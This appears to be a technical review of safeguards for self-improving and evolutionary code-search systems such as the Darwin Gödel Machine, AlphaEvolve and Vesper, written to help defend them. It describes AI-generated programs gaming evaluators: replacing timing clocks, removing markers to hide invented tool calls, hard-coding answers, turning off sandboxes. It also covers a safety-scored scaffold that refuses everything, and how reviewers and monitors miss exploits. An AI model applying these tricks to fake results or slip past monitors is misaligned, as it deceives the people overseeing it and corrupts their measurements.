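Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman discuss searches that keep producing new things instead of converging on one goal in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). Such a search is useful because its results surprise the people running it, which also makes it hard to control. Restrictions tight enough to guarantee safety might rule out intermediate results the search needs to build on. Sheth and colleagues argue in *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that alignment, predictability and control are difficult to maintain in a system that never stops changing.

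Researchers can measure how much a safeguard reduces creativity, and so far the reduction looks small. The best AgentBreeder scaffold on a reading test scored 79.0 when the search also selected for safety and 72.3 when it did not. On a science test, the scores were 39.2 with safety selection and 41.2 without, a difference within the margin of error. However, these were short searches on narrow tasks, and the systems in the two papers are much more open-ended.

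In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes the stronger claim that competition between companies and between militaries will subject AI to natural selection, and that this will favour agents that deceive people, gain power and look after their own interests.

Hendrycks's argument depends on what decides which agents get copied. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed script chooses the parents, so an agent that cared about its own survival would have more descendants only if caring about survival raised its score. Farmers have bred tamer animals with the same kind of control over which ones reproduce. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with markets and arms races, where no single developer sets the selection rule and agents spread by selling or winning. None of the experiments described here includes that kind of competition, so they do not test his prediction.

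AgentBreeder's red mode tests whether selection alone can produce unsafe agents. Claude wrote the scaffolds without being told to make them unsafe. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe replies to 81.6% of requests. The worst hand-designed scaffold did so for 76.8%, and the margins of error overlap. The most capable scaffold from the same run gave unsafe replies to 26.0%, so capability and harm did not rise together.

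### Putting safety into the score

If selection favours whatever the score measures, developers could measure safety as well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose this in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, suggesting that agents might then evolve better safeguards or become more transparent. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) suggest in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that each new agent should pass safety tests before it produces the next one.

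AgentBreeder's blue mode shows how this can work or fail. Rosser and Foerster ran it separately with each of three capability tests: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They also measured helpfulness, which the search did not use.

| Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest hand-designed | DROP 71.4, MMLU 79.2, GPQA 30.8 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
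| DROP run, most capable | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| DROP run, safest | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU run, most capable | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| MMLU run, safest | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA run, most capable | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| GPQA run, safest | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| GPQA run, final choice | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The scaffold with the highest safety score in the GPQA run gamed the metric by answering every request outside its field with a stock apology. This counts as a safe reply to a harmful request but doesn't help users with harmless ones. Rosser and Foerster excluded the scaffold because of its low helpfulness and chose another.

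The paper reports an average safety gain of 79.4%, but the gain varied greatly across the three runs. Compared with the safest hand-designed scaffold, safety more than doubled in the DROP and MMLU runs. In the GPQA run, after the exclusion, it rose by only about a fifth, and the margins of error overlap. The scaffold chosen in the DROP run also scored 62.0 on capability, against 78.0 for the best hand-designed one, although the paper says that capability held steady or improved.

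*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) guards against blanket refusals by requiring a minimum level of usefulness. It also measures usefulness and security separately, whereas adding them together can hide a weakness. For example, an agent that scores 90 for working code and 50 for security has a higher average than one that scores 68 for both, although half of its code is open to attack. Harmony Harness keeps several agents, each the best under a different weighting of the two goals, and compares agents by their largest weighted shortfall from the targets. With equal weights and a target of 100 for each goal, the balanced agent ranks higher because its largest shortfall is 32 points, compared with 50 for the other agent.

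A safety score can also overfit to the tasks used in the search. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that combined working code and security in one score. On one benchmark, security rose by 20.0 points on the search tasks but did not rise on unseen ones. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 on the unseen ones. Its scoring rule may not be the main reason its gains carried over better, because Harmony Harness also separates general improvements from those specific to one benchmark. On the second benchmark, it gained 21.4 points on the search tasks and 10.7 on unseen ones, so only about half of its improvement carried over on each benchmark.

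## Making the evaluator harder to exploit

A search keeps whatever scores well, so the most direct defence against exploits is an evaluator that doesn't reward them. Customers of Google's AlphaEvolve service write their own evaluators, and Google Cloud's guidance for them, *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, describes an evaluator with three stages. It inspects the code without running it, tests whether the program works correctly, then measures its performance. A program that fails the inspection skips the other stages and gets a huge negative score, such as −10¹². Repeat runs, code review and held-out tests can catch some of the remaining exploits.

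### Inspecting the code

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends rejecting any program that uses certain Python names, including `os`, `sys`, `inspect` and `exec`. These let a program reach the operating system, examine the code that called it or run text as code. The check would stop a program that used `os` to delete the evaluator's answer files. But the banned names do not include `open`, Python's function for reading and writing files, and many exploits need no special functions. One mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". An evaluator that counts the items in such a list will get whatever number the program's code sets.

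Google also advises checking that the code outside the editable block is unchanged. This catches direct edits to the evaluator but not changes that a program makes while it runs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, give an example from KernelBench, which times kernels with one of Python's clock functions. A submission can replace that function with one that always returns zero, so the evaluator reports an infinite speed-up even though its file is unchanged. Running the timer in a separate process that the submission cannot modify prevents this.

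How much code a model may edit also matters. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when models could rewrite whole files instead of submitting diffs. *Progress over Points* (2025) lets models change any part of a program that trains a language model, but the evaluator then overrides the data and sequence length settings and substitutes its own loss function, so tampering with those does not affect the score.

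### Correctness tests and exact checks

Correctness tests reject programs that skip the work, but only if the tests check the right property on the right inputs. GenProg's empty list passed because the evaluator checked only the order of the numbers. Also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have rejected it.

Lange and colleagues fixed kernel evaluation in a similar way after the problems with the AI CUDA Engineer. Their benchmark, robust-kbench, uses more varied starting values and can test a kernel's backward pass as well as its forward pass. The forward pass computes a network's output and the backward pass computes the slopes that gradient descent needs, so a trick that fakes the output doesn't necessarily produce the right slopes.

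Improving a benchmark does not correct earlier results. Before comparing new kernels with the AI CUDA Engineer's archive of about 30,000, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest archived kernel for each of 59 problems. It rejected any kernel that gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, then moved on to the next fastest.

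Some problems allow an exact check instead of a sample of tests. In the circle-packing task, circles i and j do not overlap if

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

With 26 circles, the evaluator has to check 325 pairs for overlap, plus 104 conditions that keep every circle inside the square. A computer stores each ordinary decimal number as an exact fraction, so the evaluator can make these comparisons without rounding and reject even an overlap of a trillionth.

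The verifier that checked a function only at selected points could also be exact if it accepted only step functions with steps of equal width. Such a function is non-negative everywhere if every step is non-negative. The integral the verifier must maximise is then linear between regularly spaced values of t, so its maximum must occur at one of those values.

Formal proofs, like the Lean proof for one of AlphaEvolve's constructions, can cover infinitely many cases, but they establish only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, a program proven to sort every list correctly could still fail to ever release its memory.

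### A penalty that is too small

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four of five tests scores 0.8. If every failure got the same score, a nearly correct program would rank no higher than a useless one. Google also suggests treating hard constraints as penalties that grow with the size of the violation. A program can then raise its score by breaking a constraint if the gain exceeds the penalty.

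Suppose the evaluator for the sorting program uses 100 test lists and calculates

objective = lists per second − w × number of lists sorted wrongly.

| Program | Lists per second | Wrong lists | w = 10 | w = 50 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts every list | 310 | 0 | 310 | 310 | **310** |
| Skips the longest list | 400 | 1 | 390 | 350 | 300 |
| Skips the ten longest | 900 | 10 | 800 | **400** | −100 |
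| Returns every list unsorted | 5,000 | 100 | **4,000** | 0 | −5,000 |

With a penalty weight of 10, the program that sorts nothing wins. A weight of 50 eliminates it, but the program that skips ten lists still beats the correct one. The correct program wins only if the weight is above 90, a limit set by the program that gets just one list wrong. A later variant that gained more speed by skipping one list would need an even larger penalty.

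Google's remedy is to increase the weight substantially. A safer rule ignores speed for any program that sorts a list incorrectly and gives it a score of −10,000 plus the number of lists it sorts correctly. This still ranks faulty programs by how close they are to working, but none can outrank a correct program. The evaluator must replace the original score instead of subtracting from it. Otherwise, a false score of ten billion, like those in Vesper's runs without detection, would still be almost ten billion after a deduction of 100,000.

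Partial credit can also steer a search away from a full solution, even when the search isn't exploiting the evaluator. One mathematician using AlphaEvolve needed a set of hyperplanes that sliced every edge, and warned that a set that sliced 99% of the edges could look very different from one that sliced them all.

### Repeat runs and timing

Google advises running each program twice on the same input and comparing the outputs. This catches programs that guess at random and happen to be right, but a program that looks up stored answers gives the same output both times, so it passes. Another check flags programs that finish within microseconds, because they have probably hard-coded the answer. A program can evade this check by waiting before it returns its answer.

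Google also recommends fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so that scores are repeatable. However, if a fixed seed also generates the test inputs, the search can adapt to those inputs. The KernelBench evaluator that Zhong and colleagues hardened uses unpredictable seeds for this reason. An evaluator can be both repeatable and unpredictable if it draws a new secret seed each round and uses it for every program in that round. It then has to rerun older programs on the new inputs to compare them fairly.

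### A second agent as reviewer

Vesper's second agent reviews each candidate after scoring, and those it flags as exploits cannot become parents. A reviewer like this can recognise hard-coded answers and tricks that nobody has written a rule against.

The review can also happen before the code runs. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains models for machine-learning engineering, OpenAI's o3-mini reads the code first, and flagged code gets a reward of −0.5 without running. The researchers added this step after models learned to shuffle a sample answer file and submit it as a solution. Reviewing first saves computation, but a review after the run could also use the score as evidence, since some scores are impossible.

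Any reviewer needs a definition of cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This definition suits a search that needs valid scores, but the reviewer has to know what the evaluator intended, which may not be clear from the code.

Review takes up part of the budget even when there is nothing to find. The reviewer never flagged a candidate from Vesper's smaller model, but review still reduced the number of candidates by 3% in one comparison and 8% in the other.

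With the larger model, the number of candidates fell by about a quarter. In all four comparisons, review added about 13,000 to 31,000 tokens per candidate, so the proportional increase is largest when candidates take few tokens to produce. Review added proportionally less to the cost than to the token count because the reviewer was the cheaper model. If the extra 29,000 tokens per candidate in one condition all came from review, reviewing its 338 candidates cost about $10, while the whole run cost about $390 at the larger model's price.

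### How many exploits get through

Suppose a search produces N candidates, a share h of them are exploits, and the reviewer misses a share m of those. The expected number that enter the population is N × h × m, and if the cases are independent, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − (1 − hm)ᴺ. For a search with 500 candidates:

| Share that are exploits | Reviewer misses 1% | Reviewer misses 10% | Reviewer misses 40% |
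|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 enter (5% chance of any) | 0.5 enter (39%) | 2 enter (87%) |
| 8% | 0.4 enter (33%) | 4 enter (98%) | 16 enter (over 99.9%) |

At an exploit rate of 8%, a reviewer that catches nine exploits out of ten will almost certainly let at least one through. To keep the chance of letting any through below 5%, it could miss no more than about one exploit in 800. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many exploits Vesper's reviewer missed.

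False alarms usually matter less than missed exploits. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of the 460 honest candidates, the search loses about five of them. A strict reviewer is therefore often worth using, unless the honest programs it rejects are the most original ones.

### What detection tests show

The main tests of exploit detectors use coding agents or benchmarks, not evolving populations, so they measure how well a detector works before any search has adapted to it.

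*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. Language models then judged the submitted code, and human reviewers checked the flagged cases. As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1% of honest submissions and missed 2 of the 12 hacks (16.7%). With so few hacks, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The reviewers did not check every unflagged submission, so there may be hacks that every method missed.

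Detection was much worse on TRACE, a set of 517 coding session records, 268 of which contain a hack. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write these sessions to specification, and software engineers checked them. In the January 2026 version, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 63% when it compared several sessions and 45% when it saw one at a time.

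The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but defines it as a macro F1 score. F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged sessions that are hacks) and recall R (the share of hacks flagged) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for honest sessions. A detector that flagged 30% of TRACE's hacks and no honest sessions would score 59%. The published score therefore does not give the miss rate, which could be well above 37%.

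The judges often mistakenly accepted a hack because the user in the session had accepted it, or because the agent had openly described what it was doing. Reviewers in an evolutionary search could be misled in the same way by persuasive comments in a program.

Comparing several candidates should be easy in a search, since the archive contains many related programs. But the models were worse at identifying the type of hack when more of the compared sessions were hacks, so comparison may help least after an exploit has spread through the population.

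### Held-out tests

Google advises testing the winning program on held-out data after the search. This exposes programs that memorised the visible tests. In EvilGenie, no hard-coded solution to a clearly specified problem passed the held-out tests, but three of Claude's solutions that relied on patterns in the tests did. The held-out tests were drawn at random from the original test set, so they shared its gaps. Failing a held-out test does not prove a hack, since four of the 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

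The search must have no access to the held-out data. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) showed with scripted attacks that protecting the scoring code did not stop a program from training on the test data. Blocking access to the data left the scoring code exposed, and only the two defences together stopped every attack.

Test data can also leak through error messages. A program could be written to fail and include the hidden inputs in its error text, which the model would see in its next prompt. *AgenticEvolve* withholds printed output and full error reports from the model for this reason. Google's design instead passes logs and failure details back to the model so that it can learn from its mistakes. Users of that design therefore have to make sure the logs contain no hidden data.

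*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) uses 160 tasks during the search and reserves another 448 for a single evaluation at the end. All nine models scored lower on the held-out tasks than their average best score during the search. Some of that difference may be luck, because selecting the best score so far favours lucky runs. Using the held-out tasks to choose a winner creates the same bias. With 20 equally good finalists, the best held-out score will on average be too high by about 1.9 standard deviations of the measurement error, so an unbiased result requires a third set of tasks.

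### Attacking the evaluator first

Developers can also look for exploits before running the search. Zhong and colleagues asked three leading models to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without solving them. The models did not see the evaluators' code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

The hacker-fixer loop uses three agents to repair tasks whose evaluators can be exploited. The hacker tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task, the fixer changes the evaluator to block the exploit, and the solver attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the loop discards the change. Otherwise, the hacker tries again. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, and the fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

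The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then tested the repaired evaluators with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on published exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench evaluator needed an extra repair. The "solver" in that run was a fixed reference solution that never used the standard method for loading custom kernels, so the loop did not detect that it had blocked that method. The final evaluator rejected every honest solution until the fixer relaxed two of the defences. None of the 98 attacks attempted without hints succeeded (49 by Gemini and 49 by Claude Opus 4.7), but that is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

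Terminal Bench tasks vary much more, and the benchmark's repaired evaluators rejected more attacks but also more honest solutions. The loop can block only the exploits that its hacker finds. Some tasks cannot be repaired. For example, one requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it, and the evaluator cannot distinguish the result from ordinary deletion.

### Why a search finds a detector's blind spots

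A detector's miss rate can rise during a search even if the detector never changes. Suppose it catches 99% of exploits that hard-code answers but only 20% of those that use rounding errors, and at first 90% of exploits are hard-coded. The exploits it misses become parents, and their offspring use the same type of exploit, so the share that use rounding errors grows.

| Round | Hard-coded answers | Rounding errors | Share of exploits caught |
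|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 20% |

The detector removes the exploits it catches, so most of the surviving exploits are ones it misses. This happens even if the search has no information about the detector. Hiding the detector's code makes deliberate evasion harder but does not stop this selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's marker experiment, the agents could not see the checking functions either, and one still got a perfect score by removing the markers.

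When a reviewer's errors are random, each candidate that uses an exploit gives it another chance to pass. If the reviewer catches a certain trick 90% of the time and seven candidates use it, there is a 52% chance that at least one will pass. Telling the model why a candidate failed could make an exploit pass sooner, because the model can then rewrite the part that triggered the rejection.

A brief search found no experiment that measured how quickly a detector loses accuracy in an evolving population. Developers can check for this loss with a second detector, or a person's review of a random sample, whose results don't affect selection. If this check finds many exploits among accepted programs, a low rejection count from the first detector doesn't show that exploits are rare. After improving the detector, developers should rerun it on the whole archive, because programs whose exploits passed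 the old version may still be used as parents.

### Revising the problem during the work

People often discover loopholes only after a search has exploited them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Before each run, a critique agent checked the problem definition for known loopholes, and users could test their evaluator on a small scale. The study, by AlphaEvolve's own developers, found the critique agent useful but did not count the exploits it prevented. Exploits remained common, and one user said that runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating.

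The mathematicians usually responded by stopping the run, changing the problem definition and starting again. One participant's records show a series of short runs followed by runs that lasted several days. This order makes sense because a short run can reveal a loophole before the search spends days exploiting it.

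## Sandboxes and the parts a search may not edit

An evaluator usually has to run a program to score it, and a running program can delete files, use up the computer's memory or contact other machines. A sandbox limits what the program can reach. Most of the systems described so far also separate the code that the search may change from the code that it may not.

### What a sandbox restricts

Many sandboxes are containers, which give a program its own files and processes but share the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine (the host). Docker is the best-known software for running them. Each limit guards against a different kind of damage:

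| Limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Files: the program can reach only its own working folder | deleting or reading the host's files |
| Processes: the program cannot control others outside the sandbox | stopping or altering the evaluator while it runs |
| Network: no connections, or only approved ones | sending out data, downloading solutions, attacking other machines |
| Time, memory and processor use | one faulty program stalling the whole search |
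| Credentials: passwords and access keys stay outside | spending the owner's money or acting under the owner's name |

Some of these limits can also protect the score from tampering. The GenProg program that deleted the evaluator's answer files could not have done so without access to them.

Time limits matter even when no program is hostile. Suppose a search has four evaluation workers, a normal program takes one minute to evaluate, and 2% of programs contain an endless loop. Without a limit, all four workers will be stuck after about 200 programs on average. With a 30-minute limit, the search continues, and the average program takes 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.58 minutes. A five-minute limit reduces this to 1.08 minutes.

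Credentials are harder to keep away from an agent than from an ordinary program, because the agent has to call a language model. Either the sandbox has an access key and a network connection to the model provider's servers, or a program outside the sandbox makes the calls for the agent.

Isolation can be fast. SecurityBrief UK describes a sandbox feature in Google's Cloud Run service that hides the service's environment variables, where developers often store keys, and blocks outgoing connections by default. In Google's example, starting, running and stopping 1,000 of these sandboxes took an average of half a second each, far less time than a language model needs to write a program.

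### Four published arrangements

| System | Isolation described | Network | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | isolated sandboxes, with Docker | "limited" access | strict limit on each execution |
| Hyperagents | Docker containers with a restricted workspace | no general access, but a mirror of software packages | yes, plus memory and compute limits |
| AlphaEvolve's cloud service | left to the customer | left to the customer | 30 minutes or less recommended |
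| Vesper | a separate Git worktree for each agent | no limit described | one hour per agent |

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues also write that agents could not modify the host and that nobody used the evolved agents for real software development. The README for their released code supports only part of this description. In it, they tell users to check that Docker works and warn that the model-written code "may still behave destructively". The README lists no network, memory or time limits, so anyone who reuses the code should check those settings rather than assume the paper's safeguards apply.

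The README also tells users who get a permission error to add their account to the Docker group. On Linux, this common step normally gives the account administrator-level power over the machine, so it is more important that no agent code runs under that account outside a container.

In Hyperagents, the model reads in the command tool's description that it has no internet access but can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror. The container's settings have to enforce this restriction, because a description cannot block a connection. Zhang and colleagues report that the containers had no general access to outside networks. The mirror is a deliberate exception that lets agents add tools to themselves, but it also brings other people's code into the sandbox.

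Customers of AlphaEvolve's service run the generated programs on their own machines, which can be anything from a laptop to a supercomputer, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). This suits companies that cannot share their data or test systems, but any damage the programs cause also happens on the customer's machines.

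Google Cloud therefore tells customers to enforce the safeguards themselves. Their software should inspect the code, stop any program that exceeds the time limit, and submit a penalty score for it. Google Cloud also recommends testing the evaluator on deliberately broken functions, including endless loops, before the search begins.

A beginner following Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* could easily end up with weaker protection. The tutorial runs candidates on the user's own machine in what Google calls a "local exec() sandbox". Python's `exec` function runs text as code but does not isolate it, so the code can reach the same files and network as the program that called it unless the developer adds restrictions. Users also log in to Google Cloud on that machine as part of the tutorial, so an unrestricted candidate could use their login. For compiled languages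 such as Rust, a separate Google tutorial puts the evaluator in a container on Cloud Run.

### Worktrees prevent conflicts, not attacks

Vesper's agents read, edit and test files in a shared code repository. Up to four agents work at once, and they would overwrite one another's changes if they shared a working folder. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore give each agent its own worktree, a separate working folder that the version-control program Git links to the same repository. Four agents working in parallel finished 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one would have. In the slowest condition, this cut the running time from an estimated 70 hours to 20.

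The paper calls this "complete filesystem isolation", but worktrees only prevent accidental conflicts. A worktree is an ordinary folder, and Git does not stop a program in it from opening files elsewhere, using the network or reading the user's credentials. The worktrees also share the repository's stored history, so an agent could delete a branch that another agent's work depends on. The coding tool that runs the agents may impose its own limits, but the paper does not describe any or mention a container.

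### What the search may change

| System | The search may change | Outside the search's control |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | code in marked blocks | the rest of the program, the evaluator, parent selection |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's scaffold | the model, the diagnosis prompt, parent selection, the archive |
| Hyperagents | the task agent and the meta agent | the model, the task data, the evaluator, the number of iterations, parent selection |
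| Vesper | files in the agent's worktree | parent selection, copying between islands |

AlphaEvolve has the clearest boundary of the four. The service rejects a program if its block markers are missing or nested. Parent selection runs on Google's servers, so an evolved program running on the customer's machine cannot edit it. The evaluator is less well protected. The model cannot edit the evaluator's file, but if the candidate and the evaluator run in the same process, the candidate may be able to replace the evaluator's functions while it runs, as with KernelBench's clock. In that case, the tutorial's claim that the model cannot change how a candidate is scored may not hold.

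The papers are less clear about the other evaluators. In the main text of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues limit self-modification to the agent's own code and exclude the archive and parent selection, but their ethics statement gives the scope as the agent's code "and evaluation harnesses". The phrase may mean only that agents could run the programs that scored them, which fits the rest of the paper better. If agents could edit those programs, that would be a serious weakness.

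Vesper's first branch contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code, and every later branch descends from it. Ishibashi and colleagues recognise that capable agents may be able to modify the evaluator, but they do not say whether Vesper scores candidates with a protected copy. If it used the copy in the candidate's own branch, an agent could change how its candidate is scored, and any branches descended from that one would inherit the change.

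In some conditions, agents received the location of the SQLite database that stores every program's score and ancestry, so that they could search it. SQLite has no user accounts, so any program that can write to the database file can alter the records. The paper does not mention read-only access.

### Moving the boundary outwards

Hyperagents can rewrite almost everything inside the agent, including prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues keep the rest fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to make runs comparable. They point out that every real system has some part that agents can't edit, even if only the hardware, and suggest letting agents edit more of the system in future work.

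The main benefit so far is that people no longer have to adapt the improvement prompts by hand for each new kind of task. Allowing the search to edit more of the system also lets it fix faults that its designers did not anticipate.

An agent that cannot edit the outer loop can still create a loop of its own. Hyperagents have access to the number of iterations remaining, and Zhang and colleagues note that such an agent could run an evolutionary search within a single iteration. It would choose parents by its own rule, and the outer loop would score only the agent that the inner search produced. The time limit on each iteration restricts how much inner search is possible.

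In the preliminary experiment with editable parent selection, the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents. The agents' rules soon became complicated. Some added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and rules in several runs increased exploration when scores stopped varying. The researchers think this complexity explains why the evolved rules did no better than their own simpler rule.

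Letting agents edit the selection rule also creates a risk that the search will stop using its archive. Suppose an agent changes the rule so that the newest agent is always the next parent. Its child then becomes the newest agent, inherits the rule and is chosen next. The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress when it always used the newest agent as the parent.

Such a rule could also spread without a high score, because an agent that chooses the parents can directly favour its own lineage. Zhang and colleagues do not report this happening, and the rules they describe were ordinary search methods.

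Making the evaluator editable would be more dangerous, because the easiest way to raise a score may be to change how it is calculated. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that future systems include a part that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

### When generated code turns the sandbox off

The sandbox's own settings also need to be outside the editable code, because generated code sometimes turns the sandbox off. Zelikman and colleagues (2023) counted how often this happened with the Self-Taught Optimizer, an early system in which a language model repeatedly improved a program that improved other programs. It happened in less than 0.5% of attempts with GPT-4, and less often with the weaker GPT-3.5. In one published example, the apparent reason was to make the program run faster.

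Even a rate this low matters in a long search. If 0.4% of variants turned off their sandbox, a run of 80 variants would have a 27% chance of containing at least one that did. The payments company Klarna explored about 6,000 programs with AlphaEvolve, according to InfoQ, and a run of that size would contain about 24 such variants. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for current systems, which use different models and safeguards. The papers on the newer systems discussed here do not appear to include a comparable measurement.

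### Protecting the host and protecting the score

A sandbox can protect the host without preventing a false score. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers used to detect fake tool calls, and the evaluator recorded a perfect score. The agent made this change inside its sandbox, in code it could edit, and the host stayed safe.

The same distinction applies to other exploits described earlier:

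| Exploit | Could isolation have prevented the false score? |
|---|---|
| Deleting the evaluator's answer files | yes, by keeping the files out of reach |
| Replacing the clock that times a kernel | yes, by running the clock in a separate process |
| Returning an empty list as a sorted list | no, because the test was too weak |
| Hiding negative values between the points a verifier checks | no, because the verifier did not check everywhere |
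| Removing the markers from the log | not by isolating the agent as a whole |

Isolation helps against exploits that have to interfere with something outside the program, but not against those that fool the evaluator with the program's ordinary output. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the final test tasks prevents leaks from those tasks but does not stop agents from gaming the tasks used during the search.

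In the marker case, a better boundary inside the system might have worked. A program outside the agent's scaffold could have run the tools and recorded every call, and the evaluator could have compared that record with what Claude wrote. The agents could still have improved their own logs, but changing them would not have hidden an invented test run.

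## Lineage records and how they are used

Some exploits get past both the evaluator and the sandbox, and people discover them only later. The search's records then determine whether people can find the edit that introduced the exploit and every variant that inherited it.

### What a useful record holds

For each variant, a reviewer needs enough information to see where it came from and to run it again:

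| What to store | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Parent or parents | Which variants could have passed on a fault? |
| Full source code and the latest change | What did this edit do? |
| Prompt, including any example programs | What had the model seen when it wrote the edit? |
| Exact version of the model | Did a change of model affect the results? |
| Version of the evaluator, with its test inputs | Are two scores comparable? |
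| Logs of tool calls and test runs | How did the program get its score? |
| Score on each test | Which tests produced the gain? |

The source code is necessary because a saved prompt rarely produces the same program twice. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had each set a new best score and sent each program's original prompt to a language model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but usually none of the ten matched the original, and a typical one reached 76% of the original's score.

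The Darwin Gödel Machine and Vesper both store the family tree and the code, but they differ in other ways:

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Vesper |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | tree of agents in the archive | Git branches, plus a database |
| Code changes | a diff for each self-modification | a Git branch and a diff |
| Prompts | published with the code | not described |
| Reasons for a change | the models' output logs | the agent's own summary |
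| Evaluator | setup instructions specify an exact version of SWE-bench | evaluation code in the first branch |
| Left out | agents that can no longer edit code | programs flagged as exploits |

The last row matters for later reviews because rejected programs are good examples of what to look for among the accepted ones. Vesper adds a program to its database only after the program passes the exploit check, but a search should also keep the rejected programs and bar them from becoming parents.

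Hyperagents has a more detailed record. According to *experiment logs*, a documentation page for its code, each variant has a file with its parent's number and an ordered list of code changes. In the page's example, variant 5 descends from variant 3, which descends from variant 1. Variant 5 can be rebuilt by starting with the original code and applying the changes from variants 1, 3 and 5 in that order. The system also saves the meta agent's full conversation. The example file has no field for the model or the evaluator's version, so a reviewer would need to find those elsewhere.

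### Tracing node 114

Node 114, the agent that got a perfect score after removing the markers, shows how these records can help a reviewer. A reviewer who knows only that it scored 2.0 can follow the parent links back to the starting agent and read the two diffs along the way instead of about 150. The scores of the three agents in this chain show which edit produced the gain.

On its own, the second diff looks like tidying. The reviewer also needs to know that the detector searches for the markers the diff removes, so the evaluator's code belongs in the record. After this change, the task logs should contain real tool calls without markers.

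To confirm the cause, the reviewer can restore the markers, leave the rest of node 114's code unchanged, and score it again. If the detector now finds invented tool calls, the perfect score was false. Zhang and colleagues published the diff but do not report such a test.

Sakana AI says the lineage let its researchers catch the removed markers quickly, but it does not say who examined the code, how long this took or how many variants they reviewed. Zhang and colleagues say they actively monitored scores and code changes, but they also give no figures.

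A perfect score after two edits is an obvious reason to look more closely, but an exploit that raised a score from 1.33 to 1.67 would have been much less conspicuous. Nothing in the published account shows that the researchers would have found it. The lineage saved little work in this case, because comparing node 114 directly with the starting agent would also have revealed the missing markers. A lineage is more useful when dozens of edits separate a node from the starting agent.

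### Cleaning up after a late discovery

Flaws can stay hidden for a long time. In September 2026, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* reported an accidental answer-key leak in Hyperagents and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had appeared more than a year earlier.

The sorting example shows how a team could recover from such a discovery. Suppose a search has produced eight programs, and users complain that program 7 is much slower than its score suggests. The team finds that program 7 looks up the answers to the test lists in a stored table and sorts normally only when a list is not in the table.

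| Program | Parent | Recorded score | Score on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 310 | 310 |
| 2 | 1 | 325 | 325 |
| 3 | 2 | 340 | 340 |
| 4 | 2 | 900 | 320 |
| 5 | 4 | 940 | 330 |
| 6 | 4 | 350 | 350 |
| 7 | 5 | 980 | 335 |
| 8 | 3 | 920 | 345 |

The team first stops the search and tests program 7's ancestors on new lists. Programs 5 and 4 slow down, but program 2 does not, so the exploit first appeared in program 4. The diff between programs 2 and 4 contains the table of answers.

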